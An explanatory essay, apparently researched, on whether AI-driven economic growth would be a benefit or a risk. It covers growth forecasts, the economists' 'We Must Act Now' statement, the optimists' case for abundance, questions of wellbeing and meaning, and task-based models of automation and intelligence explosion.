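# Economic transformation from AI: benefit or risk?

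## What an economic transformation from AI means, and what people disagree about

Artificial intelligence could change how much an economy produces, who does the work and who receives the income. Earlier technologies such as steam power, electricity and computers did this too. They raised output and put some people out of work, and most economists judge that the benefits outweighed the losses. Whether the same would be true of AI is an open question, because its leading developers are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do essentially all the work that people do, and some of them expect it to make economies grow several times faster than they do now. Optimists expect abundance, while others think such growth would itself be dangerous, even if it made the average person richer. Their disagreement involves a few economic quantities, which a bakery can illustrate.

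### Basic terms

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the total value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a year. It includes the bread that a bakery sells to households but doesn't count the flour separately, because the price of the bread already includes it. Real GDP is adjusted for inflation, and real GDP per person is the usual stand-in for average living standards.

Productivity is output per hour of work. Bakers who go from 20 loaves an hour to 30 have raised their productivity by half. Some of that rise may come from a bigger oven, so economists also track total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined. It rises when the same bakers, with the same oven and flour, make more bread because somebody found a better baking schedule.

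Capital is everything productive that is not labour, such as the bakery's oven, building and ordering software. In an AI economy it includes compute, the computing resources AI runs on. The labour share is the part of income that goes to people for their work. If the bakery has $100 left after it pays for flour and power, and spends $60 of that on wages, its labour share is 60 percent and its capital share is 40 percent. The real wage is what a worker's pay can buy. If a baker's pay rises by 3 percent while prices rise by 5 percent, the baker's real wage falls by about 2 percent.

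Automation means AI doing a task in place of a worker, such as taking cake orders over the phone. Augmentation means AI helping a worker do a task, as when a baker uses a sales forecast to decide how much dough to make. The same software can do both. If it lets one clerk handle the calls that used to occupy three, the bakery has augmented one clerk and automated the work of two. Growth and wages depend heavily on how easily capital can substitute for labour across an economy.

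### What growth rates mean

Growth compounds, so a small difference in the annual rate leads to a very large difference in output over a career. An economy growing at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after 25 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.6 |
| 3.5% | 20 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 11 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 33 |
| 30% | 2.6 | about 700 |

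US output grows by about 2 percent a year. In The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), a sceptical Oxford researcher compares that rate with the 10 to 15 percent predicted by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Over a working life from age 25 to 60, the economy would double in size at 2 percent growth and become about 130 times as large at 15 percent.

The speed of the transformation also affects the harms, because laws take time to pass. If the economy grew 15 percent a year, a law that took five years to draft and pass would come into force in an economy twice the size of the one its drafters studied.

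### What counts as transformative

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024), an early draft of a research agenda, traces the definition to Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who added that the change would happen much faster. Transformative AI is defined by its economic effects, whereas AGI is defined by its capability, so either could arrive without the other. For example, AI well short of AGI might remake several large industries, or governments might keep AGI out of most workplaces.

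Economists use different numerical thresholds for economic transformation. One threshold in the 2024 draft is growth in real output of at least 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the average of the industrial era. Growth that fast, or growth whose rate keeps rising, is called explosive growth. The same three economists have also used a lower threshold, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer, reports as AI that raises total factor productivity growth to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average.

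Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, instead suggest that AI may be transformative if it breaks either of two long-standing patterns in industrialised countries, fairly steady growth in output per person and a fairly steady share of income going to workers. AI could therefore transform an economy without speeding up its growth, if it moved enough income from workers to owners. The investor Vinod Khosla would look for AI that can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. A problem with this measure, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues note, is that people have probably already automated more than 80 percent of what they did in 1800.

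In September 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, published *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a volume of sixteen studies edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026). The editors asked contributors to assume the arrival of what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a data center": millions of AI systems at least as good as the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster. The findings describe what would follow from that assumption, so a reader who doubts it can still accept them.

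According to the introduction by Agrawal and colleagues, a chapter by Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz shows that GDP misses free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. GDP figures could therefore understate how fast an economy is changing.

Most forecasts are far below the thresholds. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with typical baseline forecasts of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run.

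The survey also included a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave it a 14 percent chance on average. In that scenario, the median economist expected annual growth of 3.5 percent by 2050. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* estimates that the US economy would then reach $54.7 trillion in 2050, a quarter larger than at 2.5 percent growth. Total factor productivity growth would rise from 1 percent in 2025 to 2.5 percent in 2050 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). If 1 percent is close to the historical average, the median economist expects productivity growth to fall short of the bar of 3 to 5 times that average, even in this scenario.

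People disagree about why the forecasts differ so much. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) says they differ because AI researchers expect AGI and economists, with a few exceptions, do not. That is probably only part of the explanation. When the survey's researchers broke down the disagreement among their experts, they traced most of it to different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less to different beliefs about how fast AI would improve.

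The Oxford sceptic, for example, argues that manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20 percent of the US and British economies, so doubling productivity there would raise total output by only 20 percent. But spread over ten years, that gain would add about 1.8 percentage points a year, nearly doubling current growth. The conclusion that AI will disappoint depends on two further assumptions that an optimist would reject: that the gain comes only once, and that AI does little for care, construction and hospitality.

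The extent of AI adoption is also uncertain. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that 60 to 75 percent of adults in most OECD and G20 countries use generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10 percent of people use it daily for work, according to Common Dreams' *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’*.

### Five separate concerns

People who worry about AI-driven growth often treat several concerns as one, but economists have begun to separate them. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists income distribution, decision-making power, safety risks and transition dynamics as separate challenges. The concerns below are grouped slightly differently. Each can be true while average living standards rise, though this holds only up to a point for loss of control and catastrophe.

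Losses during the transition fall on people whose work disappears before they can find something comparable. A 55-year-old translator may never earn as much again, even if the economy recovers within a few years. Average income can hide this loss because other people's gains can outweigh it.

A falling labour share means that workers receive a smaller fraction of an economy's income, but it need not make any worker poorer. If output doubles while the labour share drops from 60 to 40 percent, total pay rises by a third. If the share drops to 25 percent instead, total pay falls by a sixth even though output has doubled.

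How much harm a falling labour share does depends on who owns the capital. If every household owned an equal stake in the companies and data centres, income that once came as wages would reach people as returns on what they own. The concern is that ownership is concentrated, so this income would go to only a few people. In the survey's rapid scenario, economists expected the richest 10 percent to hold 80 percent of US wealth by 2050, up from 71.2 percent in 2025.

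People could lose political leverage or control even if their incomes were secure. Workers can strike, and governments need the taxes they pay. A population living on transfers would have neither form of leverage over the state, however generous the payments. Decisions might also pass from people to AI systems little by little, a process known as gradual disempowerment. Rising output would then no longer be a reliable guide to living standards. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) includes a scenario in which growth accelerates but a growing share of the economy goes to AI itself, so that people no longer enjoy the proceeds.

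A higher risk of catastrophe means a greater chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Living standards can improve every year until a catastrophe, so strong economic growth is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

### The "We Must Act Now" statement

Many economists expect both gains and harms from AI. On 13 July 2026 Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Agrawal and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, released a short public statement that anticipates both. The statement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), appeared with more than 200 signers, including 16 Nobel laureates. According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), the number was approaching 2,000 two days later, and the signers ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right.

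The statement's signers believe that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They give "large-scale job displacement" as an example of a risk and "major gains in living standards" as an example of an opportunity. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to build institutions that will "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

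The signers attach no probabilities to any of this and propose no policies. Of the five concerns, they name only job loss. In separate comments, individual signers raised other concerns of their own. Korinek stressed that earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them a few years. He is on leave from the University of Virginia to lead Anthropic's work on the economics of transformative AI, according to Buie-Moltz (2026), in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*. Agrawal said that AI might raise living standards across the world or severely concentrate wealth, depending on how people redesign their political and economic systems. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say ‘we must act now’ on AI’s economic impact* (2026), wanted democratic choices because he feared that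 market forces would leave most citizens behind.

The signers also disagree about the size of the effect. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, describes the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu as the field's most rigorous sceptic of claims about AI and productivity, and says that many of Acemoglu's projections have puzzled Brynjolfsson. Both could sign because the text gives no figure for the effect.

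Several economists refused to sign the statement, mostly for reasons other than doubting that AI will matter much. The free-market economist David Henderson agrees with its first two points, on how powerful AI may become and what it could do to the economy. He is troubled by its call to build incentives, guardrails and institutions, especially by the word "steer", which sounds to him like government control. Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's long-time co-author, explains in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* that he thinks a transformation is likely or certain but doubts that it will come within a few years. He also objects that the signers put the risks before the benefits, though his own rewritten version still predicts "new risks, harms, and disruptions". He wants institutions to prepare to respond quickly rather than try to direct the technology in advance.

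The economics writer Noah Smith goes further in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, arguing that steering is nearly impossible because inventors cannot know whether a technology will replace workers or help them. His best example is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years, but their hiring and salaries boomed. Acemoglu, who helped revise the statement before signing it, answers that the current pursuit of AGI is already headed toward displacing people from meaningful work. Smith's argument is strong against any panel of experts that claims to know which inventions will create jobs. It gives less support to his suggestion that doing nothing may be best, because the same uncertainty means nobody can count on AI to help workers if it is left unsteered.

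## The case that AI growth would be a great benefit

The case for abundance has four premises:

1. AI greatly raises output per person.
2. People receive enough of that output.
3. What they receive makes their lives better.
4. The gains last.

All four have to hold, so a critic can accept that AI will multiply output and still reject the conclusion. Later sections examine whether people would receive enough and whether the gains would last. Optimists have written most about how much AI could produce and how far it would improve people's lives. Economists made a similar argument long before computers existed.

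### Keynes's prediction

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high a century later. He was writing during the Great Depression, when many people thought economic progress had ended. By his account, the average person's living standard had barely changed between 2000 BC and about 1700. It then rose about fourfold in Europe and the United States as people accumulated capital and invented new machines, and he expected both to continue. His prediction required living standards to grow by only 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year, far slower than explosive growth.

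Keynes concluded that humanity could solve "the economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, if it avoided major wars and large increases in population. He distinguished absolute needs, such as food, which people feel whatever others have, from relative needs, which they feel only because they want to be above others. He thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs and would then work perhaps 15 hours a week. He expected machines to eliminate jobs faster than people could find new uses for labour, but only temporarily.

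Incomes in Britain and the United States have since grown about as much as Keynes predicted, yet most full-time employees still work more than twice his 15 hours. In *Labor's Paradise Lost* (Project Syndicate, 2012), Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky blames distribution, arguing that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. Relative needs are probably part of the explanation too. A family that wants a better house than its neighbours have can't cut its hours unless the neighbours cut theirs. Keynes predicted growth correctly but not how people would use it, which is a good reason to assess the premises separately.

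### What AI's developers predict

Today's optimists expect a larger change within a decade or two. Amodei's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, gives the most detailed account. He assumes that the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" already exists and asks what it would achieve in its first 5 to 10 years. His main estimate is that it would advance biology and medicine as far in that time as human scientists would in 50 to 100 years.

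Amodei argues that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people more than once, so he infers that a shortage of talent is what limits the pace of discovery. Some discoveries could have come much sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria use CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI systems could pursue them in parallel. Amodei therefore expects discoveries to come at least ten times as fast. He doubts the speedup would reach a hundredfold, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

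The inference about talent is the weakest step. Researchers who succeed repeatedly may also have better laboratories, more money and first pick of collaborators, and AI would not necessarily supply those.

The benefits on his list include:

- prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases
- a fall of 95 percent or more in cancer cases and deaths
- cures for most genetic diseases and most mental illnesses
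- prevention of Alzheimer's disease
- a human lifespan of about 150 years.

Some of Amodei's health predictions have better support than others. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year for decades. A century at that pace would cut them by 87 percent, which is close to the reduction he predicts. He also points out that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, but acknowledges that this came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children, and medicine can't repeat that gain. Reaching a lifespan of 150 would require slowing ageing.

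Amodei is less confident about the economy, where laws, habits and corruption limit what intelligence can achieve. His "dream scenario" for developing countries is growth of 20 percent a year, half of it from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current GDP per person in 5 to 10 years. From his starting figure of $2,000 per person, 20 percent annual growth gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is around $13,000, so catching up would take about ten years rather than five, and population growth would delay it further.

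Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, makes bigger claims in less detail. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he estimated the impact of AGI at "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". He expects faster drug discovery, new sources of clean energy and new materials, and thinks resources might stop limiting human progress. In February he had predicted a golden age of discovery within 10 to 15 years, with treatments tailored to each patient, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea (*Demis Hassabis για Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, 2026).

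OpenAI's leaders put more emphasis on access. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) say they want to speed up economic growth and give everyone on Earth a personal AGI, which could help people understand a medical bill or start a small business. They compare AI to electricity, which changed ordinary life as more households got it. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) describes abundance as useful intelligence becoming cheaper, so that "more work becomes worth doing". The company has also suggested ways to share the gains, including public wealth funds and shorter working weeks, according to Fortune (2026).

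All of these people run companies that benefit when the public believes such predictions. Amodei raises the problem himself and gives it as one reason he had said little about AI's benefits.

### Whether output would rise that much

How far AI can raise output depends on how much research it can speed up and which bottlenecks remain. The next section discusses growth models of these effects. Most forecasters expect far less growth than Amodei or Hassabis do. At the survey median of 2.5 percent growth a year, the US economy would be about 13 percent larger after 25 years than at 2 percent, which would be welcome but short of abundance.

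A scientific breakthrough can take a long time to reach the public, even in Hassabis's own field. DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use it. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. His drug company, Isomorphic Labs, hopes to make drug discovery 1,000 times as efficient. But in February 2026, according to Ta Nea, its cancer drugs were still in preclinical testing, with human trials due to start by the end of the year.

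Amodei replies that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect an effect. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. His reply is persuasive for treatments with large, quick effects, but less so for drugs against ageing, which happens over decades. He accepts that researchers would need a faster way to test those drugs.

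### Where GDP and wellbeing diverge

Suppose that AI does raise output enormously. People's lives might improve by much more than the GDP figures suggest, or by much less.

GDP can understate gains because it leaves out most of the value of free goods. If 1,000 people each pay an accountant $200 a year to prepare their taxes, and AI then starts doing it for free, GDP falls by $200,000, although everyone still gets a tax return and now has $200 to spare. If the accountants move into new work that people pay $200,000 for, GDP returns to its old level. It shows no growth, even though people now have both the tax returns and whatever the accountants produce in their new jobs.

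Altman made a similar point in March 2026, predicting that GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world", according to Fortune (2026). Falling prices alone would not reduce real GDP, but a service that becomes free is no longer counted in it.

Economists can estimate some of the missing value by asking people how much money they would want to go without a product. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the share who refused at each price, the paper estimates that the average user would want $124.50 for the month. With 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, compared with worldwide consumer revenue of about $14 billion for the main AI companies. Nguyen's tracking page, also titled *What is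 generative AI worth?*, puts the annual value at $183 billion for July 2026. The latest increase came from new users, since the average value per user fell slightly after March.

Users varied widely around that average. The median user in March wanted only about $11, so a minority of enthusiasts accounts for most of the total. The choices were also hypothetical, and people don't always do what they say they would. On the other hand, 12 percent of users refused even $500, so the true average could be higher.

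$183 billion is about 0.6 percent of US GDP, which was $29.3 trillion in 2024 according to the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025). The blog warns against reading too much into such comparisons, because GDP measures production and the survey measures benefit to consumers. Even so, the value consumers get from chatbots without paying for it is small compared with what the optimists predict.

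US government statisticians have tried another method, which treats free content as something people receive in exchange for watching advertisements. *The Progression of "Free" Digital Content to AI* (Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, 2026) finds that including this content adds only 0.04 percentage points to average growth between 1929 and 1995, but has a substantial effect on recent growth.

GDP is an even worse measure of the benefits of longer life. If a drug gave everyone ten more healthy years of retirement, GDP per person would fall, because the same number of workers would be supporting more people.

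GDP can overstate gains when people spend money on competing with each other. If AI raises GDP by 10 percent in two rival countries, and each spends the increase on autonomous weapons to keep up with the other, households consume no more than before and neither country is safer. Contests for status can have the same result. If parents spend twice as much on tutors to win places at a university that admits 1,000 students a year, the tutoring industry doubles in size but the university admits no more students. Nguyen points out that accidents, pollution and natural disasters can also raise GDP, because people spend money on repairs and cleanup.

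A malaria vaccine and an arms race could add the same amount to GDP, so whether growth makes lives better depends on what the extra output consists of.

### Satiation and status

If Keynes was right that people can satisfy their absolute needs, each further increase in output should matter less. Economists often assume that every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. Amodei gives GDP per person as about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, so on this assumption an extra $2,000 a year would help someone at the sub-Saharan average as much as an extra $75,000 would help someone at the American average. Growth that went mostly to rich countries would therefore do much less good than one would expect from the total increase in world output.

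Medicine is the strongest part of the case for abundance, because health is an absolute need that even the richest countries haven't met. People still want good health when they are rich, and one person's recovery from cancer takes nothing away from anyone else.

Relative needs are much harder to meet, because if everyone's income triples, nobody moves up the ranking. The technology analyst Ben Thompson took up this problem in *AI and the Human Condition* (Stratechery, January 2026), a response to the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Trammell and Patel had argued that once AI and robots can fully replace workers, nearly everything will eventually belong to whoever was richest at the time, or to their heirs, unless governments tax capital heavily.

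Thompson asks why this would matter if robots already gave everyone all the food, clothing and services they wanted. He thinks the remaining complaint is envy. He argues that people judge their lives by comparison, and that social media has extended the comparison from their neighbours to strangers on private jets. Technology has made people richer in absolute terms while making many feel poorer.

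He answers that human nature has a good side too, and that anyone who expects envy to survive AGI should also expect people to keep wanting each other's company and work. They will prefer human partners, artists and podcasters, even if machines are technically better. Some paid work would then remain in human-intrinsic goods, which people value partly because a person provides them.

Thompson's point about consistency is fair, but it doesn't show that such work would employ most people or pay them well, because one popular podcaster can serve millions of listeners. He also treats inequality mainly as a matter of hurt feelings. But people who own nothing might have everything they want this year and still depend on the owners' goodwill for next year, which would leave them insecure even if they envied no one.

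### Work and meaning

Many people get more than pay from a job. Marinescu's *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article* separates wellbeing into income, happiness, and meaning and purpose. AI could raise incomes and still leave people with less purpose.

Keynes himself looked forward to the age of leisure with "dread". He feared a general "nervous breakdown", and pointed to the wives of wealthy men in his day, who no longer had to cook and clean but couldn't find anything more enjoyable to do. He thought most people would, for a long time to come, need some work to be content, and wanted to share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts.

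The economist Pascual Restrepo, quoted in the newsletter Faster, Please, has a different worry. People have seen through their work that they make society better off. If half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI, he writes, "we would not be missed".

Amodei thinks an activity isn't meaningless just because an AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to trouble them. He enjoys swimming and video games, which have no economic value, and believes that meaning comes mostly from relationships. This answers Keynes's fear that people would have nothing to do well. It only partly answers Restrepo, because someone can enjoy swimming without feeling needed. But people's family and friends would still need and miss them even if their employers didn't.

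Betsey Stevenson, a labour economist at the University of Michigan, describes the promise of AGI in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* as a standard of living for all of humanity above that of today's wealthiest nations. She doubts that losing jobs would leave most people without purpose. According to the university's Ford School, she points out that people's sense of purpose tends to be lower in countries with higher GDP, and says that purpose comes from people's connections to others in their community.

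Her evidence weakens the claim that jobs are the main source of meaning, but it should also worry optimists, because if people in richer countries have less sense of purpose, further growth might reduce it again. A comparison between countries can't show whether growth is the cause, since rich and poor countries also differ in religion, family size and much else. And many people find their community at work, so they could lose it along with their jobs.

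The developers don't claim to have solved this problem. Altman and Pachocki say that automating everything would be "unfulfilling" as well as dangerous, and expect people to keep deciding what is worth doing. Hassabis leaves the nature of meaning and purpose after AGI as an open question for all of society. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Cave (2026) argues that people must not only avoid disaster but also decide which transformations they want.

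### The cost of delay

If AI growth would bring large benefits, delaying it would do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", where the condition is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, according to Mindplex's summary of the paper, *Bostrom on AI development*.

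About 62 million people die each year. Suppose that AI-assisted medicine would eventually prevent 20 million of those deaths annually, building up to that number in equal steps over ten years. If AI arrives a year late, every step comes a year late, and medicine prevents 2 million fewer deaths in each of those ten years, or 20 million in total. A three-month delay would result in about 5 million more deaths.

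The same reasoning applies to poverty. In Amodei's dream scenario, GDP per person in sub-Saharan Africa rises from $2,000 to about $12,400 in ten years. If the growth starts one year late, GDP per person in the tenth year is about $10,300. The difference is slightly more than the region's GDP per person today.

These calculations assume that a delay only postpones the benefits. But human researchers would find some of the same cures in the meantime, so a delay would do less harm than calculated. Developers might also use the time to make AI safer. Bostrom takes this into account, but usually concludes that any delay should be short. In a passage quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 445*, he favors launching AGI as soon as possible when the danger is low, with a pause of perhaps a couple of months if safety research is advancing exceptionally fast.

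Bostrom would accept surprisingly high risks. In his simplest model, success gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and therefore a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If people alive today have about 40 years left on average, a 3 percent chance of success gives them 42 expected years, so going ahead is better in this model despite a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. The same arithmetic would justify killing 97 of every 100 people so that the other three could live for 1,400 years. Almost nobody would accept that, which suggests that adding up expected years of life leaves out something important.

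The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that most people have never agreed to such a gamble. He rejects the argument that experts could take it for them because people don't understand their own preferences. Bostrom's model also counts only people alive now, so it gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. Bostrom himself says that choosing the best timeline overall would mean considering important factors he leaves out, and the risk of extinction needs a fuller comparison with the benefits of growth.

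Governments could slow down the most general AI systems while letting drug-discovery tools go ahead, since a tool like AlphaFold is far from AGI. It is uncertain how much of the medical benefit this would preserve, because Amodei expects the biggest medical gains to come from AI that can do nearly everything a biologist does.

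## How AI could speed up growth, and what could hold it back

The case for abundance depends on AI greatly raising output per person. Forecasts range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to growth that keeps accelerating. Many of the economists making these forecasts use the same kind of model, which treats production as a collection of tasks. They disagree mainly about how many of the tasks AI will do, and how much the remaining tasks would limit the gains from those it does.

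### Production as a collection of tasks

A bakery has to mix dough, bake it, ice cakes, take orders and make deliveries. A task model treats the whole economy as a set of tasks like these. It assumes that people can do all of them and machines can do only some. When machines become able to do another task, firms can move the workers who used to do it to tasks that machines still can't do.

The effect on total output depends on how well doing more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the price of one input falls by 1 percent relative to another. The elasticity is 0.5 if buyers respond by using 0.5 percent more of it relative to the other input, and 2 if they use 2 percent more.

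Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are gross complements. When one of them gets cheaper, buyers use only slightly more of it, so its share of their spending falls and the other's rises. Trammell and Korinek give food as an example, since people spent a larger share of their income on it when it was scarcer. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are gross substitutes, and the one that gets cheaper takes a growing share of spending, as factory-made goods did after the Industrial Revolution. At 1, the shares stay the same. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of 0, because extra left shoes are useless without right ones.

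### How a few tasks can hold back the rest

Suppose that tasks fall into two groups, A and B, that each group accounts for half of all spending, and that the elasticity between them is 0.5. If the economy performs *a* times as much of group A as before and *b* times as much of group B, then

total output (start = 1) = 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*).

If AI makes group A ten times as plentiful and group B stays the same, output rises by a factor of 1.8. If AI makes group A free and unlimited, 1/*a* falls to zero and output only doubles.

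The arithmetic is the same as for a car journey. A driver who covers 60 kilometres of motorway and 60 kilometres of mountain road, both at 60 kilometres an hour, needs two hours. Even if the car were infinitely fast on the motorway, the mountain road would still take an hour, so the average speed would only double.

The result is very sensitive to the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Output if group A is 10 times as plentiful | 100 times | Unlimited |
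|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

The doubling leaves out the people who used to do group A's tasks. If they made up half of all workers and all move to group B, the economy can do twice as much of group B's work, and output rises to four times its old level. More generally, with an elasticity of 0.5 and plenty of machines, output is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the share of tasks that still need people. Automating 90 percent of tasks would multiply output by 100, and automating 99 percent would multiply it by 10,000, so most of the gain comes from the last few tasks.

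Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a model of this kind to explain how automation and steady growth can coexist. In Trammell and Korinek's account, output grows at a constant rate if firms automate a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year and build enough machines to do them. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year gives growth of about 2 percent, roughly the US rate. Growth of 30 percent would require firms to automate about 12 percent of the remaining tasks every year. AI could therefore take over many tasks without speeding up growth if it merely kept automation at its past pace.

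People also take on new tasks over time. Nobody was a web developer in 1980, for example. Measuring how fast AI is mastering today's tasks may therefore make full automation seem closer than it is. Trammell and Korinek point out, however, that people have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, so machines that matched all of them could do the new tasks too.

### Machines that build machines

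If machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines, growth could become much faster. At present, there are too few people to work with extra machines. Trammell and Korinek report that capital and labour are still gross complements, or at most on the borderline, where the elasticity of substitution is 1. If machines became gross substitutes for workers, capital could drive growth by itself.

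Fully automated factories worth $100 million might produce $40 million of goods a year, including robots and factory parts. If the owners reinvest $30 million and $10 million of equipment wears out, the stock of factories and their output both grow by 20 percent a year, even if nobody invents anything. If inventors also keep making the factories more productive, the growth rate itself rises every year, which is explosive growth.

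This route has three conditions. Machines must be able to replace workers in making consumer goods as well as machines, or consumption will still depend on the supply of labour. Owners must reinvest enough of the output. Other inputs, such as land or energy, must not tightly limit production.

Economists have argued most about the last condition. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income, a share that is not noticeably rising, and that humanity uses energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth. They therefore treat resources as a mild drag, with an elasticity of 1. In that case,

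growth rate = productivity growth / (1 − capital share).

If productivity grows by 1 percent a year, the economy grows by 1.5 percent a year when capital receives a third of income, as it does now. It would grow by 20 percent a year if capital received 95 percent of income and natural resources received the rest. If natural resources were instead gross complements to everything else, growth would eventually stall unless people kept finding ways to use them more efficiently.

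The sunlight figure makes a permanent energy shortage look unlikely, but it doesn't show how quickly anyone could build the power plants. An economy growing by 20 percent a year doubles in less than four years, and it would have to double its power supply as often unless it used energy more efficiently.

Full automation could also arrive without cheaper robots, because rising wages would eventually make expensive ones worth using. If a robot that could replace a $50,000-a-year worker cost $200,000 a year to run, wages growing by 2 percent a year would reach that level after 70 years. Anyone who expects explosive growth within a decade or two is therefore assuming that capable machines will get cheaper quickly.

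### AI that does research

The other route is through better technology. In a standard model of research,

growth rate of technology = constant × R^λ / A^β,

where R is research effort and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because twice as many researchers don't make twice as many discoveries in a year: some duplicate each other's work, and some experiments have to wait for others. The exponent β is above 0 if discoveries get harder as technology advances. The ratio λ/β, which can be called *r*, is roughly the number of times technology doubles when research effort doubles.

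Human research effort depends on the number of researchers, which grows slowly. If AI did the research, better technology would raise output, the extra output would pay for more computers, and those computers would do more research. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on *r*, the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. When *r* is 1/3, a doubling of research effort leads to a third of a doubling in technology, then a ninth, then a twenty-seventh. When *r* is above 1, each round is larger than the one before, and growth becomes explosive.

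Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that *r* is about 1/3 for the whole economy. At that value, automating research would not produce explosive growth unless AI also automated much of production. But *r* may be higher for AI researchers than for human ones. The average ability of human researchers has probably fallen as research has expanded, and correcting for that decline raises the estimate to 3/5. The correction is relevant to AI because a company can run many copies of its best model.

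The ratio is higher still in the fields that matter most to AI. Computer chips have improved about five times as fast as the industry's research workforce has grown, which suggests an *r* of 5 if chipmakers gained nothing from research in other industries. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put *r* above 1. The first systems to fully automate AI development might then create dramatically better ones within months, without more computers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines this kind of "intelligence explosion" as one that compresses years of advances into months or less.

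Even a low *r* allows a burst of progress. According to Trammell and Korinek, if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. Five more years at the same pace would raise the number to 640 million, and if they all worked on research, total effort would be 65 times what humans provide now. With an *r* of 1/3, this would eventually make technology about four times as productive as it would otherwise be. At 2 percent growth a year, a gain that size takes 70 years.

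### When the two routes combine

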